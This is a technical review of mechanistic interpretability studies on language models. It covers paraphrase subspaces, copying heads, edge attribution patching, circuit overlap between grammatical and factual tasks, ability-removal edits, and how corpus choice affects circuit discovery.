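High similarity between paraphrases is not enough, because a layer that gave every sentence the same activation would score perfectly. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, therefore require activations to stay close when only the wording changes and to move apart when the meaning changes. They score a direction v by

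λ(v) = variation along v when the meaning changes / variation along v when only the wording changes

If the variation along a direction is 4 for changes of meaning and 0.5 for changes of wording, its λ is 8. The directions with the highest λ form the "invariant subspace".

Dasgupta and colleagues' corpus has 1,400 groups of 41 sentences. One group starts from "What is the official language of France?" Its paraphrases include "Which language holds official status in France?", while "What is the national currency of France?" keeps the topic but changes the meaning. They found a separate subspace for each group and tested it on sentences they had not used to find it. Meaning and wording were most strongly separated in the middle and late layers.

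In nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, they also replaced the part of the last token's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from another sentence. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it came from the same group but had a different meaning, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

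Paraphrases have a small effect partly because the method picks directions along which they hardly differ. Swapping nearly equal values should change little, whatever those directions encode. A fairer control would move the activation by the same distance in other directions. Word overlap may also contribute, since the paraphrase about France repeats "official", "language" and "France", while the question about currency keeps only "France" among its content words. The rest of the activation encodes more than wording, because swapping it also changed the output, even between paraphrases.

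Since each group has its own subspace, these results don't identify a component that handles paraphrase in general. They are causal evidence that some directions affect the output, but not that those directions carry meaning independently of the words.

### Copying that turns into paraphrasing

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish attention heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy whole words or names. They found both kinds by activation patching on prompts in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice. In the clean prompt, the first occurrence of the sequence ends with a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". In the corrupted prompt, they replaced the whole first occurrence with other random tokens.

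They patched each head just before the model reached "w" and measured the probability of "ax" one token later. If patching a head raised that probability, the head probably carried information about the whole word. To find token-copying heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token. The two rankings of heads had little overlap.

They then ablated the top heads of each kind, replacing their activations with averages over ordinary text. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept-copying heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at verbatim copying. Ablating the token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either group of heads can do it. This is good causal evidence for two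 routes, although the effects of ablating token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and the separation was weaker for words that form a single token.

When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", moved a phrase and dropped "not without pleasure". With the same number of heads ablated, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list.

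These examples suggest that a meaning-level route normally works alongside exact copying and becomes visible when exact copying fails. But they don't measure how often the ablated models preserve the meaning, and the sentence lost some of its content. The researchers chose 32 because it produced the effect without stopping the models from copying altogether. The examples also don't show that models use this route when asked for a paraphrase. Ablating the concept-copying heads during ordinary rewording would test that.

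The route may also work mostly on individual words. Copying the meanings of "bad", "person" and "good" is not enough to preserve who becomes what. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to sentence meaning. Across three model families and 20 translation directions, it identifies one small group of attention heads that produces the target language and another that preserves the meaning of the sentence. Ablating either group selectively disrupted its function. Whether the meaning heads also matter for rewording within one language remains to be tested.

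### What a causal test of paraphrase needs

There is less causal evidence for paraphrase than for facts or syntax. Acevedo and colleagues did not intervene while the model was generating text, and the head ablations mostly concern copying and translation. Wahle proposes using types of paraphrase to study circuits in future work.

Paraphrase generation is hard to study partly because a good paraphrase can begin with many different words, so there is no single logit to track. Paraphrases also rarely line up token by token. Judging whether two sentences are paraphrases is easier to study because the answer can be "yes" or "no", and PAWS-style swaps keep the words aligned. A researcher could ask a model whether "A bad person can become good" means the same as "It is possible for a bad person to turn good", then swap "bad" and "good" in the first sentence and patch between the two prompts.

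Late components that only carry the word "yes" would also score well, like those that carry the answer letter in a multiple-choice question. Phrasing half the questions to ask whether the meanings differ would help, because the same judgement would then require the opposite answer.

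## Whether facts, syntax and other abilities use different components

The studies so far place factual recall mostly in middle MLP blocks, filler-gap dependencies in a few attention heads, and agreement in a mixture of heads and neurons. These results are hard to compare because the researchers used different models, methods and kinds of component. Applying one method to many behaviours in the same model allows a fairer comparison. Hanna and colleagues did this in 2025, finding a circuit for each of ten tasks.

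### Scoring every connection

Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components, so patching each one separately on 500 prompts would take about 16 million runs of the model. Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients instead. For an edge from component u to a later component v, the score is

score = (z′ − z) · g

where z and z′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient g gives the rate at which the output measure, such as the logit difference, changes with v's input on the clean prompt. The product estimates how much the measure would change if the researcher corrupted only that edge. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge.

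The estimate can be badly wrong when the measure doesn't change in a straight line. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the measure equals this number up to 2 and then stays at 2. Corrupting the edge lowers the measure from 2 to 0. But the measure is flat around 4, so the gradient there is 0 and the edge gets a score of 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, the technique that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. They replaced g with its average over K blends of the two prompts:

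score = (z′ − z) · (1/K) Σ g(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to K

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. They used K = 5. If the number in the example rises in equal steps, the five blends give 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two blends and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4. The score is then −4 × 0.4 = −1.6, close to the true change of −2.

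The scores are still rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of only 0.27 between the original scores and the effects of real patching. In the 2024 study, integrated gradients gave a correlation above 0.8 on all six tasks but did not make the full ranking of edges more accurate. They mainly helped find the few edges that matter most.

To build a circuit, the researcher averages each edge's score over the corpus and ranks the edges by absolute value, so that the circuit includes edges that make the right answer less likely. The researcher then keeps the fewest top-ranked edges needed to reach a chosen level of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues used 500 examples per task and a threshold of 85%.

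### Grammar and the use of language

Their ten tasks follow a distinction that Kyle Mahowald and others draw between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meaning. Functional competence is using language to do other things, such as recall facts, reason or follow a story.

| Group | Task | Prompt and answer | Change in the corrupted prompt |
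|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → are | "key" |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | The heroine went home because → she | "hero" |
| Formal | Words like "ever" | The customer that the managers liked has → never | "No customer", which allows "ever" |
| Formal | Categories of things | Roses are a type of → flower | "Diamonds" |
| Formal | Inflecting invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two → trults | Two first, then one |
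| Functional | Indirect objects | Alice and Bob went out. Alice gave water to → Bob | An unrelated name replaces the second "Alice" |
| Functional | Tracking objects | The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the → apple | A different box |
| Functional | Coloured objects | I see an orange textbook … What color is the textbook? → orange | Other colours and another object |
| Functional | Later years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 → 43 to 99 | "1801" |
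| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital, → Paris | "Italy" |

The tasks also included naming a country from its capital, the reverse of the last task. The five models were Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B, all without instruction tuning.

For each pair of tasks, they measured edge overlap and cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of one task's performance the other task's circuit recovers. The results were averaged across models, and the table shows the medians over pairs of tasks.

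| Tasks compared | Edge overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 one way, 0.05 the other |

Nearly all the overlaps are far above the value of about 0.005 expected for two random circuits with 1% of the edges each. But the formal circuits share hardly more edges with one another than with the functional ones, so there is no sign of a single set of edges for language. Closely related rules, such as the types of agreement that Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared, could still share edges.

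Cross-task faithfulness separates the groups better. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them well, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The two capital tasks formed another, separate from the formal tasks and the other functional ones. They also had the highest edge overlap, 0.43. The separate clusters are the study's most direct evidence that factual recall and grammar use different components, although the capital tasks cover only one kind of fact.

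### Why the two measures disagree

Overlap counts every shared edge equally, but faithfulness depends on what the shared edges do. For example, the connection from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial, but it counts as only one edge. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The first circuit may perform the second task fairly well if those 20 edges account for most of the effect on the second task, but it may fail completely if they are minor.

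A circuit's size also affects how well it performs other tasks. In the 2024 study, the circuit for categories of things recovered 0.61 of GPT-2 small's performance on naming a capital's country, but the capital-country circuit recovered only 0.2 of its performance on categories. The overlap in components was 0.58 in both directions. The category circuit was much larger, so it probably contained more of what other tasks need. This pair is also hard to divide into formal and functional tasks, because recalling that roses are flowers may work much like recalling that Tirana is in Albania.

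The 2025 results fit the idea that grammatical tasks share a few important edges but differ in many unimportant ones. However, a median faithfulness of 0.11 means a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of another formal task's performance. The clusters show that formal tasks resemble one another more than they resemble other tasks, not that one circuit can do them all. Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups more clearly when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or from neurons.

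### Removing one ability at a time

If abilities use separate machinery, it should be possible to remove one and leave the rest intact. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried this by training a small change to a model's weights:

new W = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices of rank r. With r = 2, the change to each weight matrix depends on only two directions in the matrix's input. Training reduces the difference between the log probabilities of the right and wrong answers, while penalties keep the change small and limit its effect on ordinary text.

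Fu and colleagues used three kinds of data:

- sets of 200 to 400 items for each of 24 abilities, such as translation, world knowledge and moral reasoning, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and people filtered;
- the 67 sets of BLiMP, for grammar;
- a separate evaluation set, also written by Claude, with about 50 new items per ability, to detect damage to other abilities.

They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which started with a perplexity of 11.12 and an average score of 49.7% on the evaluation set.

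| Ability removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Perplexity after | Average score on all abilities after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 76.3 | 65.8 | 12.36 | 45.4 |
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.11 | 51.6 |
| Common sense | 94.9 | 56.4 | 12.42 | 37.9 |
| Language generation | 100.0 | 77.8 | 50.60 | 41.5 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5 | 75.0 | 11.04 | 51.9 |
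| Average of all 24 removals | 67.5 | 41.6 | 13.90 | 47.2 |

Selectivity varied widely. Removing mathematics left the other measures almost unchanged, while removing common sense lowered the average score by nearly 12 points. The result for world knowledge is weak. The percentages fit a test of 38 items, on which the model's correct answers fell from 29 to 25, and the average score fell by 4.3 points. An average over 24 abilities can also hide damage to a related ability, because a fall from 80% to 40% in one ability would lower the average by less than 2 points.

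The zero for mathematics is suspicious. In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues define accuracy as how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A model that couldn't distinguish the answers would score about 50%, so a score of zero suggests that the model still distinguishes them but now gives the wrong one a higher probability. The training objective, as written, encourages this, because the difference can keep falling below zero. But some of the original accuracies are also far below 50%, so this table may use a different definition of accuracy.

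Fu and colleagues also compared their method with eight others on five abilities, including identifying indirect objects. On that task, their edit lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points and left perplexity at 11.2. Adding noise to components chosen by causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. The trained edit therefore did less collateral damage than noise, but this doesn't show that it locates the ability better, because only the edit was trained to protect other text.

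The largest changes came in early layers for word forms, in later layers for syntax, and in middle to late layers for complex reasoning. Edits for similar grammatical tasks also resembled one another. But the best place to disrupt an ability may not be where the model normally carries it out, a mismatch that Hase and colleagues found with factual edits.

### Components that every task needs

Some overlap between circuits gives no information about the abilities. In the 2025 study, every MLP block belonged to every circuit, and most of the edges common to all circuits ran between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone and consider it the main source of overlap. Excluding the backbone shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The excluded part must include more than the edges common to all circuits, because if those edges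 made up half of every circuit, any two circuits would overlap by at least a third.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits found for the same task by two discovery methods overlapped less, at 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks.

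Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific. Ablating a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. Whether two abilities use different components therefore depends on the size of the component, because they may use the same MLP blocks but different neurons within them. Li and Subramani did not test grammar, so their figures don't measure how separate its components are from those for factual recall.

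### Other differences between the tasks

The formal and functional tasks differ in more than the kind of competence they test. Most of the formal prompts are a few words long, while the prompts for tracking objects contain a list of boxes. The answers to the grammar tasks are mostly short, common words like "are" and "she". The answers for indirect objects, boxes and colours all appear earlier in the prompt, so a model could find them with a general copying mechanism. These three tasks had an average edge overlap of 0.27, and each overlapped somewhat more than most tasks did with one that only required repeating a random token. What they share may therefore be simpler than "situation modelling".

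The tasks also differ in difficulty. The models scored at least 86% on every formal task, but Llama-3 scored 55% on indirect objects and OLMo scored 42% on tracking objects. When a model often fails a task, averaging over all its attempts mixes the mechanism that solves the task with whatever causes the errors.

Differences in circuit size also limit the possible overlap. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of all edges and the coloured-objects circuit 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24. Making every circuit the same size would remove this limit, but it would add unimportant edges to some circuits or omit important ones from others.

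### Unrelated abilities in the same format

Two corpora can show overlapping components just because they share a format. Suppose one contains the question "Which city is the capital of France? A. Paris B. Rome" and the other contains "Which word follows 'The keys to the cabinet'? A. are B. is". The corrupted prompts replace "France" with "Italy" and "keys" with "key", so the right answer changes from A to B in both.

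In this invented example, 20 edges recall the capital, 20 different edges handle agreement, and 60 edges match the result to an option and produce its letter. Each circuit has 80 edges, and the overlap is 60/100, or 0.6, although recall and agreement share no edges. If the model had to continue "France, whose capital," and "The keys to the cabinet" instead, the 60 letter edges would drop out of both circuits and the overlap would be zero.

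Cross-task faithfulness would expose the problem here. If the researcher ran the capital circuit on the agreement question, the agreement edges would receive corrupted activations and the letter edges would pass on B. But if the corrupted prompts only swapped the two options, the edges for recall and agreement might drop out of the circuits, as with the relabelled options in the supernova question. Both circuits would then contain only the same 60 letter edges, so their overlap would be 1 and each would perform the other's task perfectly.

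### Varying format and ability separately

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) compared two answer formats by asking models to judge the same items in separate prompts, once with a rating from 1 to 5 and once with a label such as "yes" or "no". For judgements of grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads analysed were in the circuits for both formats, 9 were only in the rating circuit and 5 were only in the label circuit. Researchers who test one ability with ratings and another with labels could mistake such differences for differences between the abilities.

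Prompt format only partly determines which components a model uses. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two prompting styles shared an average of 73% of the attention heads it associates with a task, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates can produce different circuits even for verb agreement. Low overlap between two abilities is therefore stronger evidence that they use different components if two corpora for the same ability overlap strongly.

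The most careful separation of format from ability so far concerns arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared three prompts like these in five models:

| Prompt | Answer | Requires calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is | 5 | Yes |
| The answer to two times one plus three equals is | five | Yes |
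| The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is | two times one plus three | No |

The circuits for the first two prompts were similar despite their different vocabulary, but those for the first and third differed even though both prompts contain the same expression. Kisako and colleagues also found that arithmetic circuits were largely separate from those for agreement, pronouns and categories. They compared circuits with 2.5% or 5% of edges, or enough edges to reach 85% faithfulness, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a single rule for circuit size.

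The third prompt is an imperfect control because Kisako and colleagues score only the first token of the answer. To produce "two", the model only has to convert the first number. Some of the difference between the circuits could therefore come from how much of the prompt the model needs to process.

A similar test for facts and grammar could use two prompts. The factual prompt would be "The capital of France is", where the answer is "Paris", and its corrupted version would change "France" to "Italy". The grammar prompt would be "The capital of France", where the next word should be "is" rather than "are", and its corrupted version would change "capital" to "capitals". The prompts would have nearly the same vocabulary and length, but one answer would still be a city and the other a verb. Multiple choice would make the answers match too, but both tasks would then again share the edges used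 to choose a letter.

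## Whether one corpus captures one mechanism

Hanna and colleagues found one circuit per task by averaging each edge's score over hundreds of prompts. This assumes that the model does the same computation on every prompt. If it handles some prompts one way and the rest another, the average mixes the two mechanisms, and any comparison with another task's circuit uses that mixture instead of a single mechanism.

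### Indirect-object prompts

Much of the evidence on this question comes from prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers have studied these prompts often, partly because even small models do well on them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* summarises the algorithm that Kevin Wang and others described in GPT-2 small: find all the names, remove the duplicates and output the rest.

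The usual corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a new name, such as "Peter", so no name is repeated and the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". A researcher could instead replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. A component that only detects whether a name is repeated does the same thing in the original and the "Mary" version. Patching between those two would therefore miss it, but patching between the original and the "Peter" version could find it.

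A small change to the prompt can also make the algorithm useless. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) includes a variant that adds "Mary was talking on the phone" before the words about John's gift. Both names now appear twice, so removing duplicates leaves no name to give as the answer. GPT-2 small's accuracy fell from about 99% on ordinary prompts to 68.4% on this variant, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 100% on both. Llama must have another way to find the answer, and it may use that on ordinary prompts too. A corpus of ordinary prompts can't show which method it uses, because both give "Mary".

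### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues first tested what happens when a corpus deliberately mixes two mechanisms. One of their tasks was addition ("10 + 50 ="). Another was entity binding. For example, one prompt puts medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They made three corpora of 600 prompts each: addition only, binding only, and half of each. For each corpus, they scored the model's edges using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and kept the top 5% as that corpus's circuit. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts per task. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

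| Corpus used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's task, so the model probably uses a different mechanism for each. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on both tasks as the separate circuits, so a researcher who saw only its scores would have no reason to suspect it contains two mechanisms.

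Faithfulness can't reveal the mixture because it measures whether a circuit contains enough of the model, not whether every prompt uses all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that addition depends on 50 edges and binding on 50 others. Each edge scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other, and no other edge in the model scores above 0.1. If the corpus mixes the tasks evenly, all 100 edges average 0.5, so a circuit of the 100 top-scoring edges includes both sets. On an addition prompt, the binding edges contribute little and faithfulness stays high. If only 5% of the prompts involved binding, its edges would average 0.05 and could rank below other edges and drop out of the circuit.

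The edges of the real mixed circuit fit this account. 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges. It still matches that circuit's score on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit was dispensable. Llama has roughly a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has plenty of room for two mechanisms.

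### Variants of the same task

A corpus for one task could accidentally contain a mixture like that of addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, the fourth being to continue a repeated sequence of names. The variants differed in the number of people or objects, the sentence structure, or the vocabulary. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on comparable variants of the same task. They counted a test as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise from resampling the test prompts.

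| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The pairs come from three models, and 101 of the 136 concern entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The 86 one-way results don't require two separate mechanisms. In one case, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, while a circuit for two numbers worked only for its own variant. Adding three numbers may require everything that adding two does, plus something more. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms, but even these had a median edge overlap of 0.45. At that level, two circuits of equal size share about 62% of their edges. The median for the other pairs was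 only slightly higher, at about 0.55. Circuits can apparently share most of their edges and still differ in those that determine whether they transfer.

Some differences are also gradual. When the prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap between circuits was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and fell steadily to 0.41 for the first and eighth. The model seems to use one mechanism, or a blend of several, whose parts change with position, rather than switching between two mechanisms.

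Changing the variant can also change the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts. The corrupted prompt replaces one name when the story has two people, but two names when it has three. Patching might then isolate something different in each variant, so a circuit could fail to transfer even if the model solves both in the same way.

### Grouping the prompts first

To address this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, they keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution score. They compress each set into 20 numbers, use a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts, and find a separate circuit for each group.

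This worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every group contained prompts from only one task. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. All the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The groups' circuits worked on different variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in one more. Circuits from random groups showed such a division in two pairs.

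For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones. Rai and colleagues also had to tell the algorithm how many variants each single-task mixture contained, because it made too many groups when it chose the number itself. A researcher with an ordinary corpus wouldn't know this number. The method can therefore suggest where mechanisms differ, which is all Rai and colleagues claim for it, but finding no clear groups is weak evidence that a corpus involves only one mechanism.

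### Two groups of agreement templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a sharper division for subject–verb agreement. The study found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences generated from many templates. The templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

This overlap may be so much lower than Rai and colleagues' 0.45 partly because the circuits differ in size. Each circuit here was for one sentence and was just large enough to make the average error small. Rai and colleagues kept 5% of all edges, which leaves more room for edges that many computations need.

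The templates also differ in where the noun that changes appears. In some, it comes early, as in "The boy from the girls" and "The boys from the girls". In others, it is the last word, as in "The boys that the girl" and "The boys that the girls", so the model can predict the verb from that word without an attention head moving the noun's number from an earlier position. If the two groups follow this division, the result would show that near and distant agreement use different edges, which is less surprising than a dependence on wording alone. Comparing templates with different wording but the same distance between noun and verb would separate these explanations.

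The study concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. That doesn't follow, since many templates can share a circuit, as the agreement templates did when they produced only two groups. Its practical warning is better supported, since in one case a circuit chosen on one sentence to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs in another. The study also looked at models trained to have few non-zero weights, which might have forced different templates to share a circuit. In these models, the circuits for different templates of a coding task overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount.

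Circuits can also differ when the template stays the same. Researchers had already found that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients can select quite different edges when they draw a new sample of sentences. Part of the problem is that the method multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation, as though the activation changed equally at every step between the corrupted and clean prompts. The study's alternative, called conductance, weights each gradient by the change that actually occurs:

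score = Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the activation at step k and gₖ is the gradient there. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then to 5, while the gradient is 2 during the first step and 0 during the second. The output measure changes by 2 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2, which is the value conductance gives. Integrated gradients gives 5 × (2 + 0)/2 = 5. Across four samples of 1,000 sentences, circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from the older method, and often more.

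### Circuits that survive rewording

Other circuits depend less on wording. Feldhus and colleagues traced the circuits that models use to judge text, then reworded the instructions in their prompts and traced the circuits again. The new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other. The overlap fell noticeably only when they renamed the labels that mark the parts of the prompt.

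This is the right comparison, but its strength depends on how closely the two halves agree. In Qwen2.5-14B and in Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, the top edges varied between halves even though the components were largely the same. When the halves agree poorly, a reworded corpus can agree with the original as well as the halves agree with each other without showing that the circuit is stable.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, looked for circuits behind models' errors on arithmetic word problems. Each circuit is a small set of the MLP blocks' internal outputs, and switching it off makes the model answer correctly. They found the circuits by training a mask, first on corrected solutions and then on the model's own attempts. They did this for five types of error in each of two models, then rephrased the problems and switched off the same circuits. The table gives averages over the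 five types.

| Model | Gain in accuracy, original problems (points) | Gain in accuracy, rephrased problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 46.2 |

Accuracy rose for all ten combinations of model and error, so the circuits respond to more than the exact wording. But most of the effect disappeared in Qwen. Rephrasing also made some of the problems easier. For one type of error, it raised Qwen's accuracy before any intervention from 2% to 28%, which left fewer errors for the circuit to correct.

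Rewording may not account for the whole drop, because the scores on the original problems include results on the ones Liu and colleagues used to find the circuits. A mask can fit its training problems too closely, so the comparison also needs new problems in the original style.

These results conflict less with the template studies than they seem to. Rewording an instruction leaves the text to be judged and the form of the answer unchanged, whereas moving a noun or adding a third person changes what the model has to compute. The tests also differed in strictness. Liu and colleagues asked whether an old circuit still had some effect, while Rai and colleagues required it to do almost as well as a circuit made for the new variant. Many of the error circuits would probably fail the stricter test. No study has yet varied the kind of rewording while holding the model, the circuit size and the test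 constant.

### Starting without a chosen task

Researchers could also look for components that a model repeatedly uses together, without choosing a task first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they multiplied every MLP neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the top prediction's log probability, and kept the five neurons with the largest products in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups of up to 128, called communities.

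The researchers tested each community on new prompts, using KL divergence to measure how much an ablation changed the predicted probabilities. A community counts as explaining part of a prediction if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

- Setting its neurons to zero changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero changes it little (at most 0.2).
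- Setting the community and the other neurons to zero together changes it substantially (at least 0.7), which shows that the layers matter for this prompt.

The second and third tests leave intact a few neurons that are important for a large share of prompts. None of the tests disables attention or the remaining layers, so a community can pass even if much of the computation happens elsewhere.

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model more likely to predict words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons its top prediction is "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 from the model's original predictions, while removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions. Keeping these six and four of the always-important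 neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

The name "an" for this community is unusually well supported because the researchers tested it in both directions. Of the prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an", so the community does little else. A separate sample of 8,000 prompts, chosen without checking whether the community mattered for them, shows that it works on most uses of the word.

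Removing the neurons one at a time would not have revealed the community's effect, because the neurons mostly duplicate one another. With only the community active in its six layers, the average divergence was 0.06. Removing any one neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Not every community has this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

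Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The researchers tried thousands of communities and many combinations of layers, so they could have explained some prompts by chance. In a smaller comparison, the real communities explained 9.9% of prompts, and communities with shuffled neurons explained 2.9%. So most of the explained prompts are probably not due to chance, but about nine in ten prompts remain unexplained.

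The corpus still influences the results when a study starts without a task. Shilov and colleagues added about 489,000 curated prompts, including program code, foreign-language grammar, famous texts and quiz questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They chose these to target behaviours they already expected to depend on few neurons. They acknowledge that the communities are sensitive to the data and that frequent behaviours are easier to find.

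The method also favours certain behaviours because it examines only the last token. A language model sorted the communities by function and put 42.3% under common phrases, such as "each other". Only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation. Meng and colleagues found the decisive MLP blocks for factual recall at the last token of the subject, which this method would not have examined. The 3.7% figure therefore doesn't mean that factual recall depends on large groups of neurons.

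### Checks to ask for

Some fairly inexpensive checks would make it clearer how much a localisation depends on its corpus:

- Test the circuit on sentence patterns that played no part in finding it. New names in an old pattern are not enough.
- Compare circuits from two halves of the same data. If circuits for two templates have an overlap of 0.30, this means little when the two halves reach only 0.35, but a great deal when they reach 0.80.
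- Give random components the same treatment. Liu and colleagues started from random sets of the right size and put them through the same training. These sets averaged at most 13.5% accuracy, compared with at least 90% for the real circuits.
- Use several corrupted prompts. A component that matters with only one of them may reflect that contrast more than the behaviour.
- Report raw effects as well as ratios. Faithfulness divides by the model's own effect, so it can become enormous when that effect is close to zero.

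Comparing an ablation with a random one can also reverse the conclusion. When Feldhus and colleagues ablated the judging components shared across tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 78% to 48%. Ablating equally many random components lowered it to about 20%. The drop to 48% was therefore smaller than an ablation of that size would usually cause, so it isn't good evidence that the judging components also store medical knowledge.

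Shared benchmarks help because every method has to use the same prompts, corrupted prompts and models. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges. One of their scores is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

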